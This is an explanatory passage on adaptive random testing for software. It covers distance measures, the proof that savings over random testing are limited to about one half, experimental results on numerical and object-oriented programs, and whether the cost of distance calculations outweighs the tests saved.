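The result is very even, and a tester who can run exactly 50 tests might well want it. It is less suited to a tester who stops at the first failure, because nobody can know beforehand how many tests to arrange. According to Liu and Chen, the number of tests that random testing needs in a single run ranges from 1 to over 10/θ, which is over 1,000 for a failure rate of 1%. If the failure turns up on the 20th test of 500, most of the arranging was wasted, and the first 20 tests may not have been well spread among themselves.

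### Inputs that are not numbers

Partitioning and quasi-random sequences have mostly been used on numerical programs, because it isn't clear how to halve a set of non-numerical inputs, such as all possible customer orders. FSCS needs only a way to draw random inputs and a distance between any two of them, though the distance is the harder of the two to define.

Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of difference even for numeric inputs. In the 2004 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the second input of the program cel ran up to 300 and the third up to 10,000. Without rescaling, a difference of 3% of the range in the third input counts as much as the full range of the second. If the failure depends only on the second input, as it did for the fault in cel described in the previous section, the distance mostly measures differences that don't affect whether the program fails.

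The problem is more obvious with text inputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a string is a valid date. Suppose "2019-01-31" has passed and the candidates are "2019-01-3X" and "1998-12-24". A simple string distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ, puts the first candidate at a distance of 1 and the second at 8, so FSCS runs "1998-12-24". The program will probably handle this valid date just as it handled the first. FSCS discards "2019-01-3X" because it is so close to the earlier test, even though it is invalid and likely to take a different path through the code.

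The distance between two inputs has to reflect how similarly the program behaves on them, rather than how similar they look. Chen and colleagues say in their 2009 overview of ART that it should estimate how likely two inputs are to have the same failure behaviour. Euclidean distance often does this for numerical programs, because nearby numbers tend to go through similar computations. If the distance were zero for every pair of inputs, FSCS would be equivalent to random testing but take more computation.

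*A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs* (Barus, Chen and colleagues, 2016) defines the distance between inputs using the *category-partition method*, an older technique for designing tests from a specification. The tester lists the properties of an input that should affect the program, called categories, and divides each into choices, which are groups of values that the program should treat alike. The distance between two inputs is the number of categories in which their choices differ, including any category that applies to only one of them.

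Their example is a system that processes transactions:

| Transaction | Unit type | Customer type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: a cheque for $123.45 | cheque | business | accepted |
| y: a card payment of $543.21 | credit | personal | rejected |
| z: a shipment of 12 widgets | inventory item | business | accepted |

Transactions x and y differ in all three categories, as do y and z, so the distance between each pair is 3. Transactions x and z differ only in unit type, so their distance is 1. The amounts of money don't affect the distance, because the tester has judged that they don't change what the program does.

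Choices can also mark thresholds in numerical inputs. Chen and colleagues describe an object recognition system that behaves differently for objects larger than 1 cubic metre. With "small" and "large" as the choices, objects of 0.9 and 1.1 cubic metres count as different, while objects of 1.1 and 9 cubic metres count as the same. Euclidean distance would instead place the second pair farther apart than the first.

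This distance is zero between any two inputs with the same choices. The three categories in the transaction example have 3, 4 and 2 choices, which makes 24 combinations. Once the tester has tried all 24, every candidate is at distance zero from some earlier test, so the max-min rule ranks them all equally. Barus and colleagues instead select the candidate with the largest total distance to all earlier tests, mainly because they can compute that total quickly from a count of how often each choice has occurred. This rule still favours choices that have occurred less often.

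But totals have the same weakness here as averages had for numbers. After x, y and z have passed, another rejected card payment from a personal customer has a total distance of 6, while an accepted card payment from a business, a combination nobody has tried, has only 4. If both are candidates, the rule selects the rejected payment, which repeats a combination already tested.

Other distances need less preparation. Ciupa and colleagues compare objects in object-oriented programs by their types, the values in their fields and the further objects they refer to, which a tool can do automatically. There are also compression-based distances for text. Neither approach depends on what the program does with the input. Some researchers compare the branches of code that two tests execute, which reflects the program's behaviour much more closely but requires running a test before measuring its distance.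 This comparison is more useful for ordering existing tests, whose branches were recorded in earlier runs, than for choosing among new candidates.

Testers can write categories before running any tests, but the categories' usefulness depends on how well the testers can guess which inputs the program treats differently. In the previous section's example of a program that mishandles names with an apostrophe, a category for apostrophes would put "O'Brien" at a distance from "Brien". But a tester who thought to write that category would probably have tested an apostrophe anyway.

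## How many tests it saves, and the limit on the saving

In its first detailed experiment, FSCS needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure. The top of that range is close to the mathematical limit, because a tester who knows that failures cluster, but not where, can save at most about half the tests.

### Twelve numerical programs

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2004 on the 12 numerical programs described earlier. They planted three to nine errors in each program by replacing an arithmetic operator, a comparison, a variable or a constant. FSCS used ten candidates. In each run, FSCS and random testing started from the same random input, and the researchers counted the tests each method needed to reach a failure. They did 3,000 runs per program, nearly twice as many as needed to estimate each average to within 5%.

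| Program | Inputs | Failure rate | Random testing | FSCS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| el2 | 4 | 0.069% | 1,431 | 686 | 52.02% |
| cel | 4 | 0.033% | 3,065 | 1,608 | 47.55% |
| probks | 1 | 0.039% | 2,635 | 1,443 | 45.25% |
| tanh | 1 | 0.182% | 558 | 307 | 45.00% |
| erfcc | 1 | 0.057% | 1,804 | 1,005 | 44.30% |
| bessj0 | 1 | 0.137% | 734 | 424 | 42.24% |
| airy | 1 | 0.072% | 1,381 | 799 | 42.14% |
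| bessj | 2 | 0.130% | 802 | 467 | 41.83% |
| plgndr | 3 | 0.037% | 2,742 | 1,807 | 34.09% |
| gammq | 2 | 0.083% | 1,220 | 1,081 | 11.38% |
| golden | 3 | 0.055% | 1,861 | 1,830 | 1.67% |
| sncndn | 2 | 0.162% | 636 | 629 | 1.18% |

The figures for random testing agree well with the formula 1/θ, which predicts 1,449 tests for el2. FSCS saved more than 30% on nine of the 12 programs. The differences on golden and sncndn are small enough that they could be due to chance.

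Chen and colleagues list the types of error they planted but not the shape of each program's failure regions, so any explanation of the spread in savings is partly guesswork. The savings for the five programs with a single input were all between 42% and 45%. With one input, a connected failure region can only be an interval, so it can't be long and thin. All the very low savings were for programs with several inputs, whose failure regions can take any shape.

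Later work gives this explanation some support. When Huang, Sun and colleagues planted faults in gammq for their boundary-search experiments, the failures formed a diagonal strip, which would fit gammq's saving of only 11%. But their version of cel also failed in a strip, and cel had the second-largest saving in 2004. The two teams may have planted different faults.

### Why the limit is one half

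Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, worked out how much any testing method could gain from knowing about failure patterns. Merkel (2005), in *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, had already given the maximum gain as 50%. The proof assumes that the tester knows there is one failure region and knows its size, shape and orientation, which is more than a real tester could know. The tester doesn't know the region's location, so treats every location as equally likely.

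In the earlier example, a 20 by 20 block of failing inputs lies in a 100 by 100 domain. For simplicity, we assume that a block crossing one edge continues from the opposite edge, so it has 10,000 possible positions. As before, a passed test rules out 400 of them, or 4%, which is also the failure rate θ.

This holds for a failure region of any shape. One passing test rules out at most a share θ of the region's possible positions, and less if earlier tests ruled out some of the same ones. After n passes, at least a share 1 − nθ of the positions remain, so the first n tests all pass with probability at least 1 − nθ.

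The average number of tests, F, is the sum of the probabilities that the tester needs a first test, a second, a third and so on. If 1/θ is a whole number, this gives

F ≥ 1 + (1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ) + … + θ = (1/θ + 1)/2.

For the block, the minimum is 13 tests, compared with 25 for random testing. The minimum is half a test more than 1/(2θ). When θ is small, that half test hardly matters, and the minimum is about half of random testing's 1/θ.

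A regular grid reaches this minimum. If the tester places 25 tests 20 units apart in each direction, exactly one of them falls inside the block, wherever the block lies. That test is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so finding the block takes 13 tests on average. Random testing takes longer because its tests keep ruling out positions that earlier tests already ruled out.

In their later overview of ART, Chen and colleagues add that the limit of one half also holds when there are several failure regions. They conclude that a larger saving would require information about where the failures are. Without it, researchers would do better to reduce the computation ART needs. On the one-input programs in the 2004 experiment, ART already saved 42% to 45% of the tests, which is close to the limit.

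Chen and Merkel also studied the limits on the other two scores. After 25 tests, the grid is certain to have found the block, whereas random testing has a 64% chance. For a small failure rate θ, the largest possible gain in the P-measure is about 37 percentage points, reached with 1/θ tests. The gain is much smaller with far fewer or far more tests. With 2 tests, for example, the best possible chance of finding the block is 8%, compared with 7.8% for random testing.

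The E-measure can't improve under these assumptions. Any single input has a probability θ of lying inside a randomly placed region, so n tests find nθ failures on average however the tester arranges them. Spreading the tests only makes it less common for one campaign to find several failures while another finds none.

In a small domain, a tester can save nearly half the tests just by never repeating an input. If exactly one of d inputs fails, random testing needs d tests on average with replacement and (d + 1)/2 without. *Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing* (2006) therefore examined whether ART's advantage comes from spreading tests evenly or from avoiding duplicates. Avoiding duplicates can't explain the results for the 12 numerical programs, because their domains are so large that random tests almost never repeat.

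### How savings can exceed one half

The 52% saving on el2 doesn't contradict the proof. The measured averages are uncertain, so the true saving could be between about 49.5% and 54.5%. More importantly, the limit depends on assumptions that a real program may not satisfy.

One of these is that edges don't matter. If the 20 by 20 block has to fit entirely inside the domain, it has only 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible positions, and a well-placed test rules out 400 of them, or 6.1%. Sixteen such tests rule out 6,400 positions, and the best average falls to about 9 tests, 65% fewer than random testing's 25.

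The effect of edges is smaller at lower failure rates, but it can remain large when a program has several inputs. For example, if the failing inputs form a four-dimensional cube with the same failure rate as el2, each side of the cube is 16% as long as a side of the domain. The center of the cube therefore can't be very close to the domain's edge without part of the cube sticking out. By the same calculation, the largest possible saving is about 75%.

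The proof also assumes that the failure region is equally likely to be anywhere in the domain, so its result is an average over all locations. Any given program fails in one fixed place, and a method that happens to favour that place will beat the average. FSCS places more tests near the edges of the domain than in the middle, especially when the program takes many inputs, so it has an advantage on programs that fail near the edges.

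Something like this probably happened with el2 and cel. When a method rules out positions as efficiently as possible, the number of tests it needs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1/θ, and the standard deviation is about 0.58 times the average. For random testing, that ratio is about 1. The widths of the confidence intervals that Chen and colleagues published imply ratios of 0.68 to 0.75 for FSCS on the one-input programs, but 0.96 for cel and 1.0 for el2.

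Random testing would produce these last two figures on programs that failed about twice as often. The savings probably came from FSCS's tests landing among the failures about twice as often as random tests would, not from each pass narrowing down where the failures were. If so, the two largest savings in the experiment are poor evidence for the reasoning behind ART. FSCS might have saved far less if the same failures had been in the middle of the domain.

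A looser limit on FSCS holds wherever the failures are. The method always runs one of its k candidates, and the probability that at least one candidate causes a failure is at most kθ. With ten candidates, the average number of tests therefore can't fall much below 1/(10θ), a saving of 90%.

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists improvements above 90% for several object-oriented programs, including 94% for a list class and 92% for an event-notification system. If these figures measure the reduction in tests to the first failure, ten random candidates alone can't account for them, so the researchers must have used more candidates, drawn the inputs differently for the two methods, or had too few runs for an accurate average. The survey also lists improvements as high as 462% for programs that take strings. A saving in tests can't exceed 100%, so these figures must come from scores where higher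 is better, and the limit of one half doesn't apply to them directly.

A distance designed for a particular program can also supply information that the proof excludes. For example, if a tester has chosen good categories, the tests will reach unusual combinations sooner, and the failures may be there.

### When spreading tests helps most

Huang and colleagues list the conditions that favour ART, based on earlier simulations: a low failure rate, few input dimensions, compact failure regions, and either few such regions or one much larger than the others. The proof helps explain all of these except the number of dimensions, which is covered in its own section.

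No method can save many tests when the failure rate is high, because random testing soon finds a failure. If a quarter of all inputs fail, random testing needs 4 tests on average and the best possible method needs 2.5, a saving of 37.5%. If half of all inputs fail, random testing needs 2 and the best possible method needs 1.5.

The number of regions matters more. Suppose that the failures form r equal regions whose locations are independent of one another. Each region has a share θ/r of the domain, so n tests can rule out at most nθ/r of its positions. The probability that all n tests miss all r regions is therefore at least (1 − nθ/r)ʳ. Adding up these probabilities as before gives an average of at least about

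r/((r + 1)θ).

The largest possible saving is then 1/(r + 1), which is 50% for one region, 33% for two, 20% for four and 9% for ten. As r grows, the pattern turns into scattered points and the saving disappears. Chen and colleagues likewise found, in simulations of how the F-measure varies between runs, that ART behaved very much like random testing in the worst case.

Each of the one-input programs had four or five planted errors. If each error had produced its own region, all of equal size, the largest possible saving under the same formula would have been 17% to 20%. The actual savings were more than twice as high, so most of the failures in each program were probably in one dominant region or near the edges.

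The failure region does not have to be compact, though, because a tester who knows the orientation of a strip can still save half the tests. In the earlier example, the program fails when the first number is between 40 and 43. A tester who knew that strip's width and direction but not its location would be certain to hit it with 25 tests whose first numbers were 4 apart.

But a tester who doesn't know that the failures form a strip will spread tests over both inputs. The grid of 25 tests that was ideal for the block uses only five different values of the first input, so it has a 20% chance of hitting a strip 4 units wide. Twenty-five random tests have a 64% chance. This is a good reason for ART to keep some randomness, which stops its tests from lining up in columns. It also explains why ART can have almost no advantage when the failure region is thin.

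### Smaller gains on other programs

The 12 numerical programs are among the most common test subjects in the ART literature, and results on other programs are often weaker. Walkinshaw and Fraser (2016), in *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation*, compared ART with random testing on six units of the Apache Commons Math library and two of JodaTime, a library for dates. They used *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small error. A test set "kills" a mutant if it exposes the error.

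Each method added tests to an existing test set over 60 rounds. The table gives the average number of mutants killed:

| Unit | Random testing | ART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BesselJ | 442.83 | 442.93 | +0.02% |
| Binomial | 29.03 | 29.20 | +0.59% |
| DerivativeSin | 51.20 | 50.07 | −2.21% |
| Erf | 188.62 | 189.33 | +0.38% |
| Gamma | 206.90 | 205.60 | −0.63% |
| Romberg Integrator | 87.63 | 87.46 | −0.19% |
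| periodToWeeks | 249.52 | 271.58 | +8.84% |
| daysBetween | 50.00 | 49.53 | −0.94% |

ART did better than random testing on four units and worse on the other four, and only one difference is larger than 3%. (The survey by Huang and colleagues gives −0.62% for Erf, but the original averages give +0.38%.) Walkinshaw and Fraser didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, because they were mainly interested in their own method.

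These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2004. Walkinshaw and Fraser counted the errors found by a set number of tests, and this score leaves out much of what ART could save. A hundred tests of either kind will almost certainly kill a mutant that fails on one input in ten, and will probably miss one that fails on one input in a million. Even perfectly spread tests can make a large difference only for mutants with failure rates in between. Still, this score matters to a team with a fixed testing budget, and ART would not have improved it on most of these units.

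Walkinshaw and Fraser's method killed more mutants on average than ART or random testing on all eight units, although the advantage wasn't always statistically significant. It fits a group of models to the outputs seen so far and runs the input on which their predictions disagree most. Using the outputs helps show the tester where the program's behaviour is still uncertain. FSCS uses only the positions of passed tests, so it would treat a program that returned the same number everywhere just like one whose output changed abruptly.

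Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013), in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, compared methods by how much of a program's code the tests execute. They tested ten UNIX utilities of 90 to 842 lines, such as a calendar printer and a sorting program. They measured distance with the category-partition method and used test sets of 1 to 1,000 inputs. They recorded the share of code blocks and branch outcomes that the tests reached, along with two measures of how the tests used the program's stored values.

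With small test sets, ART generally reached more of the code than random testing. Random testing caught up as the sets grew, because most of the reachable code had already run. The one exception was a program that compares sorted files, where random testing was slightly ahead on one of the four measures with small sets.

The mutant results followed the same pattern, with ART ahead only for small test sets. But Chen and colleagues left out every mutant that 100,000 random tests had failed to kill, assuming that these mutants behaved exactly like the original program. This removed 2,755 of the 3,954 mutants that compiled, including 1,315 of the 1,388 for the sorting program. Some of the removed mutants may have failed on rare inputs, and ART should do best when failures are rare. The experiment therefore can't show how the methods compare on the errors that are hardest to detect.

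For programs with many settings, *combinatorial testing* is an alternative to ART. It chooses tests so that every combination of values for any two settings, or any three or more, occurs at least once. The survey by Huang and colleagues reports that ART needs far fewer tests than random testing to cover all these combinations, and that it performs about as well as combinatorial testing, especially when a failure depends on many settings at once. ART is therefore a reasonable choice when the tester doesn't know how many settings interact, but it isn't clearly better than combinatorial testing.

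Barus and colleagues tried the linear-time version of FSCS on 14 programs, using distances based on categories, and got the most uneven results in the survey. The method saved up to about 88% of the tests, but in the worst case, on a small scheduling program, it needed nearly 25 times as many as random testing. This can happen when failing inputs look similar to passed tests, as the invalid date did in the previous section.

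### How good the evidence is

Of the 140 papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 131 evaluated ART empirically. Fifty-eight of these used only simulations, 53 used only real programs, and 20 used both. In a typical simulation, the researcher places a failure region of a chosen size and shape at a random position in an empty domain and counts the tests until one lands inside it. Every simulation study that specified the shape of its failure regions used regular shapes, and 93% of these studies included a single square region. Only two also tried irregular shapes.

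Such simulations are useful for comparing methods, but they assume that failures cluster, so they can't show how often this happens in practice or how large the regions are. Experiments on programs with real faults could, but by the end of 2017 only 12 papers had used real faults, while more than 55 had used artificial ones. An artificial fault has to cause failures often enough for an experiment to finish, so it may be easier to find than a fault that has survived years of use.

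Many experiments also had too few runs. With random testing, the number of tests to the first failure varies so much that an average over 100 runs has a margin of error of about 20% either way. Over 3,000 runs, the margin is less than 4%. Merkel had warned that accurate comparisons need very large samples, but 46% of the papers with experiments on real programs reported 100 runs or fewer. A study of that size could detect a 45% saving, but could easily miss a 10% saving or report one that doesn't exist.

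Only 4 of the 78 papers with simulations and 26 of the 73 with experiments used statistical tests, which would have helped readers judge such results. The research community is also small, and T. Y. Chen, who led the 2004 experiment, is an author of 62 of the 140 papers. These problems don't cast doubt on the large savings on numerical programs, because the 2004 experiment had enough runs and measured most of the savings well. But they mean that nobody knows the typical saving on the faults that working testers look for.

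The evidence is thinnest for rare failures. More than half of the simulation studies went no lower than a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%, and only one went as low as 0.001%. Judging by the number of tests alone, ART should suit rarer failures. But if one input in a million fails, even a perfect method will need about 500,000 tests on average, and basic FSCS compares every new candidate with every earlier test, so choosing each test takes longer as the tests accumulate.

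## Whether the saving pays for the distance calculations

For a program that runs in a microsecond, choosing tests with FSCS can take far longer than running the tests it saves would. So whether ART is worth using depends largely on how long one test takes.

### The break-even point

Before the second test, FSCS measures k distances, one from each candidate to the only passed test. Before the third it measures 2k, and before the fourth 3k. The total for n tests is

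k(1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = kn(n − 1)/2,

or about kn²/2. With ten candidates, 100 tests require about 50,000 distances and 10,000 tests require about 500 million.

Let c be the time for one distance and t the time for one test, including the check of its output. Let r be ART's F-measure divided by random testing's, so that ART needs r/θ tests on average where random testing needs 1/θ. The tests that ART saves would have taken t(1 − r)/θ, and its distances take about ck(r/θ)²/2. ART finishes first if

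t > ckr²/(2θ(1 − r)).

The table gives this break-even time for ten candidates, assuming each distance calculation takes 10 nanoseconds, which is plausible for a program with a few numerical inputs.

| Failure rate | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25 microseconds | 45 microseconds | 405 microseconds |
| 0.0001 | 250 microseconds | 450 microseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 0.000001 | 25 milliseconds | 45 milliseconds | 405 milliseconds |

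In the bottom row with r = 0.6, ART runs 600,000 tests and spends five hours calculating 1.8 trillion distances. It saves 400,000 tests, which would also have taken five hours if each took 45 milliseconds.

When ART saves few tests, it measures more distances and has less saved execution time to offset them, so each test must take longer to run before ART saves time overall. In the 2004 experiment on numerical programs, FSCS needed 686 tests for el2, 745 fewer than random testing. At 10 nanoseconds per distance, it saves time if a test takes more than 32 microseconds. For golden, it needed 1,830 tests, 31 fewer than random testing, so a test would have to take more than 5.4 milliseconds, about 170 times as long.

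The formula slightly favors ART because it uses the average number of tests. A run twice as long needs four times as many distance calculations, so the long runs add more time than the short ones save. If ART's run lengths vary as much as random testing's, the true break-even time is twice the figure in the table. If they vary as little as in the ideal case of the previous section, the true break-even time is a third higher than the table's figure.

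*F-time* is the total time to the first failure, including the time spent choosing tests. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, only about 8% of the 131 ART papers with empirical results reported F-time, while 73% reported the F-measure.

### Arcuri and Briand's experiment

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, argued that this omission had made ART look useful when it was not. In the largest study of ART at the time, they created 3,727 mutants of 11 programs and ran nearly ten trillion tests.

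Their best-known example is a small program that classifies a triangle from its three side lengths. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) summarizes the result for a mutant with a failure rate of 0.0000151. Random testing took 10.3 milliseconds on average to find a failure, while ART took 47.7 minutes, about 280,000 times as long.

The two methods did not differ statistically significantly in the number of tests they needed. This is probably because a triangle program depends on exact comparisons, such as whether two sides are equal, and faults in these tend to produce very thin failure regions. If r is 1, ART saves nothing and has no break-even time, however slow the program is.

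Arcuri and Briand also considered what would happen if ART halved the number of tests. At this failure rate, ART would break even only if one test took about 165,000 times as long as one distance calculation, which they thought highly unlikely in practice. This judgement seems too pessimistic. If a distance takes 10 nanoseconds to calculate, the break-even time is 1.65 milliseconds per test, and many programs take longer than that to run. Even at 0.1 microseconds per distance, roughly what the 47.7 minutes imply, it is about 17 milliseconds. Their stronger evidence is that the saving disappeared on the triangle mutant.

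They then looked at testers who run a small, fixed number of tests, for whom calculating distances takes almost no time. With 15 to 50 tests, ART's P-measure was only slightly higher than random testing's, and both were low. The limit on the P-measure helps explain both results. With 50 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, random testing has a 4.9% chance of finding a failure, and perfectly spaced tests have a 5% chance if edges don't matter.

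Arcuri and Briand supported their case with a formal analysis of programs with a single input. They also proved that ART's advantage over random testing shrinks as the failure rate rises. But when failures are rare, calculating the distances takes too long.

Arcuri and Briand argued that so many earlier papers had recommended ART because researchers had used a few programs with unrealistically high failure rates and had counted tests instead of time. They concluded that the time spent calculating distances probably rules out ART in most situations unless someone drastically improves the technique.

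### Meyer's reply and the ARTOO figures

One of the papers they criticized was Ciupa, Leitner and colleagues (2008), *ARTOO*, which extended ART to object-oriented programs. In some cases ARTOO reduced the number of tests needed to find the first fault by as much as two orders of magnitude. But it took 1.6 times as long as random testing on average, because calculating the distance between two objects is slow.

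Bertrand Meyer replied for the ARTOO group in *Testing insights*. He pointed out that the ARTOO paper had printed the 1.6 figure in bold, so nobody had hidden it. He largely agreed with the critics' main point, and conceded that the paper should have followed his own earlier advice that "what counts is total time". He still found object distance attractive but thought it needed more work.

Meyer objected mainly to the use of mutants. Tools that plant faults imitate typing mistakes well, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but compilers, inspection or simple tests catch these easily. He thought that the interesting faults come from errors in the programmer's reasoning, and that there was no evidence that planted faults were realistic. His own group tested only delivered software with its original faults, so he also rejected the charge that all the ART literature relied on simulations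 or unreasonably high failure rates.

This objection affects r, since real faults might have larger failure regions than mutants and ART might then save more tests, but n tests would still require kn²/2 distances. It also weakens much of the evidence for ART, since the 2004 experiment used planted faults too. Meyer's group worked with programs whose code contains *contracts*, conditions that the program checks as it runs. Contracts provide an automatic oracle, so each test takes little time, and ART is less likely to save more time than its distance calculations take.

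*Practical Extensions of a Randomized Testing Tool* (Jaygarl, Chang and Kim, 2009) reports that ARTOO used about 20% as many tests as random testing. Combined with the 1.6 figure, this suggests that each ARTOO test took about eight times as long as a random one, though the estimate is rough because the figures are averages over different programs.

Jaygarl and colleagues also tried a simpler distance that sorts pairs of objects into four levels of similarity. They added both distances to Randoop, a tool that builds random sequences of method calls, and measured how long it took to reach a set share of the code's branches:

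| Software and target | No distance | ARTOO's distance | Simpler distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small container classes, 82% | 14,209 tests, 340 s | 12,865 tests, 338 s | 9,088 tests, 237 s |
| Java Collections, 42% | 10,700 tests, 485 s | 4,340 tests, 7,997 s | 3,518 tests, 1,977 s |
| ASM, a bytecode library, 20% | 20,469 tests, 471 s | 13,673 tests, 4,867 s | 13,802 tests, 479 s |

On Java Collections, ARTOO's distance needed 59% fewer tests than using no distance but took 16 times as long. The simpler distance needed at most slightly more tests than ARTOO's and was much faster. However, it took less time than using no distance only for the small container classes. These results are for code coverage, so they show how much time the distances take but not how many faults each version would find.

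In their survey, Huang and colleagues say that ART should not always replace random testing. They reasonably recommend it when choosing a test takes considerably less time than setting it up and running it. FSCS is one version of ART, and others need far fewer distance calculations or none, but a faster version helps only if it still reduces the number of tests needed.

### A limit for systematic methods in general

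Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, asked how much time any systematic method can spend on each test and still be more efficient than random testing. They imagined an ideal method that divides the input domain into groups whose members all pass or all fail, then tests each group once. Random testing keeps selecting inputs from groups it has already tested, but it spends no time on analysis.

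The tester wants to have checked a share x of the input domain, where one test checks its whole group. Böhme and Paul proved that the ideal method loses to random testing on average if each of its tests takes more than

1/(ex(1 − x))

times as long as a random test, where e is about 2.718. For x = 90% the limit is 4.09. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. The limit allows for groups of any size. If all the groups are equally large, random testing needs only about 2.6 times as many tests as the ideal method to check 90% of the domain, so the ideal method can afford only about 26 milliseconds.

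A more demanding goal allows more time for analysis, because random testing wastes more tests as fewer untested groups remain. For x = 99%, the limit is about 37 times the time a random test takes. Böhme and Paul derived a second limit for a tester who wants to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. That limit is higher when the smallest failing group is smaller.

Neither result applies directly to the F-measure, because Böhme and Paul excluded methods that stop at the first failure. They also assumed that every systematic test takes the same time, whereas FSCS takes longer to choose each successive test. With ten candidates and 10 nanoseconds per distance calculation, choosing a test takes 31 milliseconds after 310,000 tests have passed. If running the test takes another 10 milliseconds, the total reaches the 41-millisecond limit, and every later test exceeds it.

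### Faster versions of FSCS

Some improvements make FSCS faster by a constant factor. Processors can calculate several distances with a single instruction, which reduces c. *Candidate test set reduction for adaptive random testing* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps the best five of the nine rejected candidates and draws only five new ones. Each old candidate then needs just one more distance, to the test that has just run. This roughly halves the time spent on distances. In simulations and on 19 programs, the method found failures about as well as FSCS.

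*Mirroring* runs ART in part of the domain and copies the tests to the rest. If a tester cuts a 10-by-10 square in half at x = 5 and FSCS chooses (2, 3) on the left, the mirrored test on the right could be (8, 3). FSCS then chooses only half of the tests and compares them only with one another, so it needs a quarter as many distance calculations. But mirroring can put two tests very close together at the border, as when (4.9, 3) is reflected to (5.1, 3).

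Even with constant-factor improvements, the number of distances grows with the square of the number of tests. *Forgetting* avoids this by comparing candidates with only some of the earlier tests. If a tester remembers at most 100 tests, choosing each new test takes at most 1,000 distances. However, a new test can then land next to a forgotten one.

Starting afresh after each batch of tests shortens the distance calculations but can remove most of the saving in tests. Under the assumptions behind the limit of one half, if a tester starts afresh after every 100 tests, even perfect spacing within each batch saves only about 50 tests, because it saves almost none before the batch that finds the failure. At a failure rate of 0.000001, the distances would take about 5 seconds instead of five hours, but spread over 50 saved tests, that gives a break-even time of 100 milliseconds, more than twice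 as long as for full FSCS with r = 0.6.

*Search trees* keep all the earlier tests but avoid most of the comparisons. *VPP-ART* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a *vantage-point tree*, which divides the tests into a near half and a far half by their distance from one test, the vantage point, then divides each half in the same way. If the far half begins 4.35 units from the vantage point, a candidate 1 unit from the vantage point must be at least 3.35 units from every test in the far half. A search that has already found a test 2 units from the candidate can therefore skip the far half.

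An ordinary vantage-point tree needs all its points in advance, so Huang and colleagues modified it to accept new tests as they run. The modified search finds a close neighbour, but not always the nearest. In simulations and on 22 programs, their method was much faster than FSCS and found failures about as well or better. They state that it improved failure detection by 50% to 58%. These figures are probably effect sizes, meaning the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, in which case 50% means no difference.

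If a search needs 20 distances per candidate, the 600,000 tests in the earlier example need 120 million distances, which take 1.2 seconds instead of five hours. If r stays at 0.6, the break-even time falls from 45 milliseconds to about 3 microseconds. Real trees are slower than this because each step takes time beyond the distance calculation, and a search may have to go back and check branches it skipped. Biagiola and colleagues note that the worst case is still quadratic for one popular kind, the k-dimensional tree.

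LSH-ART, a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues, uses *locality-sensitive hashing*. Its hash functions usually put similar inputs into the same group, whereas the hash functions described earlier scatter them. Each function calculates how far an input lies along a random direction and adds a random shift. Inputs go into the same group if their results fall within the same interval, and all intervals have equal width.

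For example, with the direction (0.6, 0.8), no shift and slices 2 wide, the passed test (2, 3) has the value 3.6 and falls into the slice from 2 to 4. The tests (8, 7) and (5, 9) have the values 10.4 and 10.2 and share the slice from 10 to 12. The candidate (2.5, 2) has the value 3.1, so the search compares it only with (2, 3). A boundary between slices can separate two close inputs, so the method combines several functions. When a group gets too full, the method divides it into narrower slices.

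On more than 30 programs, LSH-ART found failures about as well as the original versions of ART and generally took less time, especially with many inputs. Huang and colleagues judged it more effective for its running time than the original versions in every scenario they tried, and better than the other fast versions in most.

### Comparing a candidate with a summary

Most of these methods need numerical inputs. For object-oriented programs, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) published an ART algorithm whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tests. Biagiola and colleagues achieve the same growth for any input that a tester can write as a sequence of symbols. Their method compares each candidate with a running summary of all the earlier tests, rather than with each test separately.

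The summary is a count of *q-grams*, which are runs of q consecutive symbols. With q = 2, the passed strings "aba", "abb" and "bc" contain "ab" twice and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. The candidate "abc" would raise the count of "ab" to 3 and the count of "bc" to 2. The candidate "cab" would also raise the count of "ab" to 3, but would add a new pair, "ca".

The method then calculates the *entropy* of the updated counts, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each pair's share of the total. Entropy is higher when there are more kinds of pairs and their counts are more even. It is 1.84 bits with "abc" and 2.13 with "cab", so the tester runs "cab".

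This takes one entropy calculation per candidate, however many tests have passed. If one calculation takes h, the method pays when

t > hkr/(1 − r).

Whether the method saves time overall no longer depends on the failure rate. With ten candidates and r = 0.5, a test has to take only ten times as long as one entropy calculation for the time saved to equal the time spent on the calculations.

Biagiola and colleagues compared three methods on a faulty palindrome checker. At a failure rate of about 0.001, random testing needed 985 tests, ART with a string distance needed 252, and the q-gram method needed 168. They took 0.1, 70 and 0.46 seconds respectively, so random testing was still the fastest. When a delay of 10 milliseconds was added to each test, random testing took 13.5 seconds and the q-gram method took 3.3.

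At a failure rate of 0.000015, the q-gram method saved about 90% of the tests. This is far more than the limit of one half, so the method must have favoured the kinds of string on which this program fails. A program with another fault might fail on other kinds of string. At a failure rate of 0.01, the q-gram method needed 123 tests, while random testing needed only 100.

Their second experiment used six web applications, where a test is a sequence of browser actions that takes several seconds. Each method had eight hours per run. All except random testing, which needs no candidates, chose from 30 candidates. The distance-based method compared the sequences.

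| Average per run | Random testing | ART with distances | Q-grams, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a test | 0.02 s | 16.7 s | 0.51 s |
| Time to run a test | 4.2 s | 5.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Tests completed | 3,877 | 1,162 | 3,807 |
| Share of page transitions covered | 83.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

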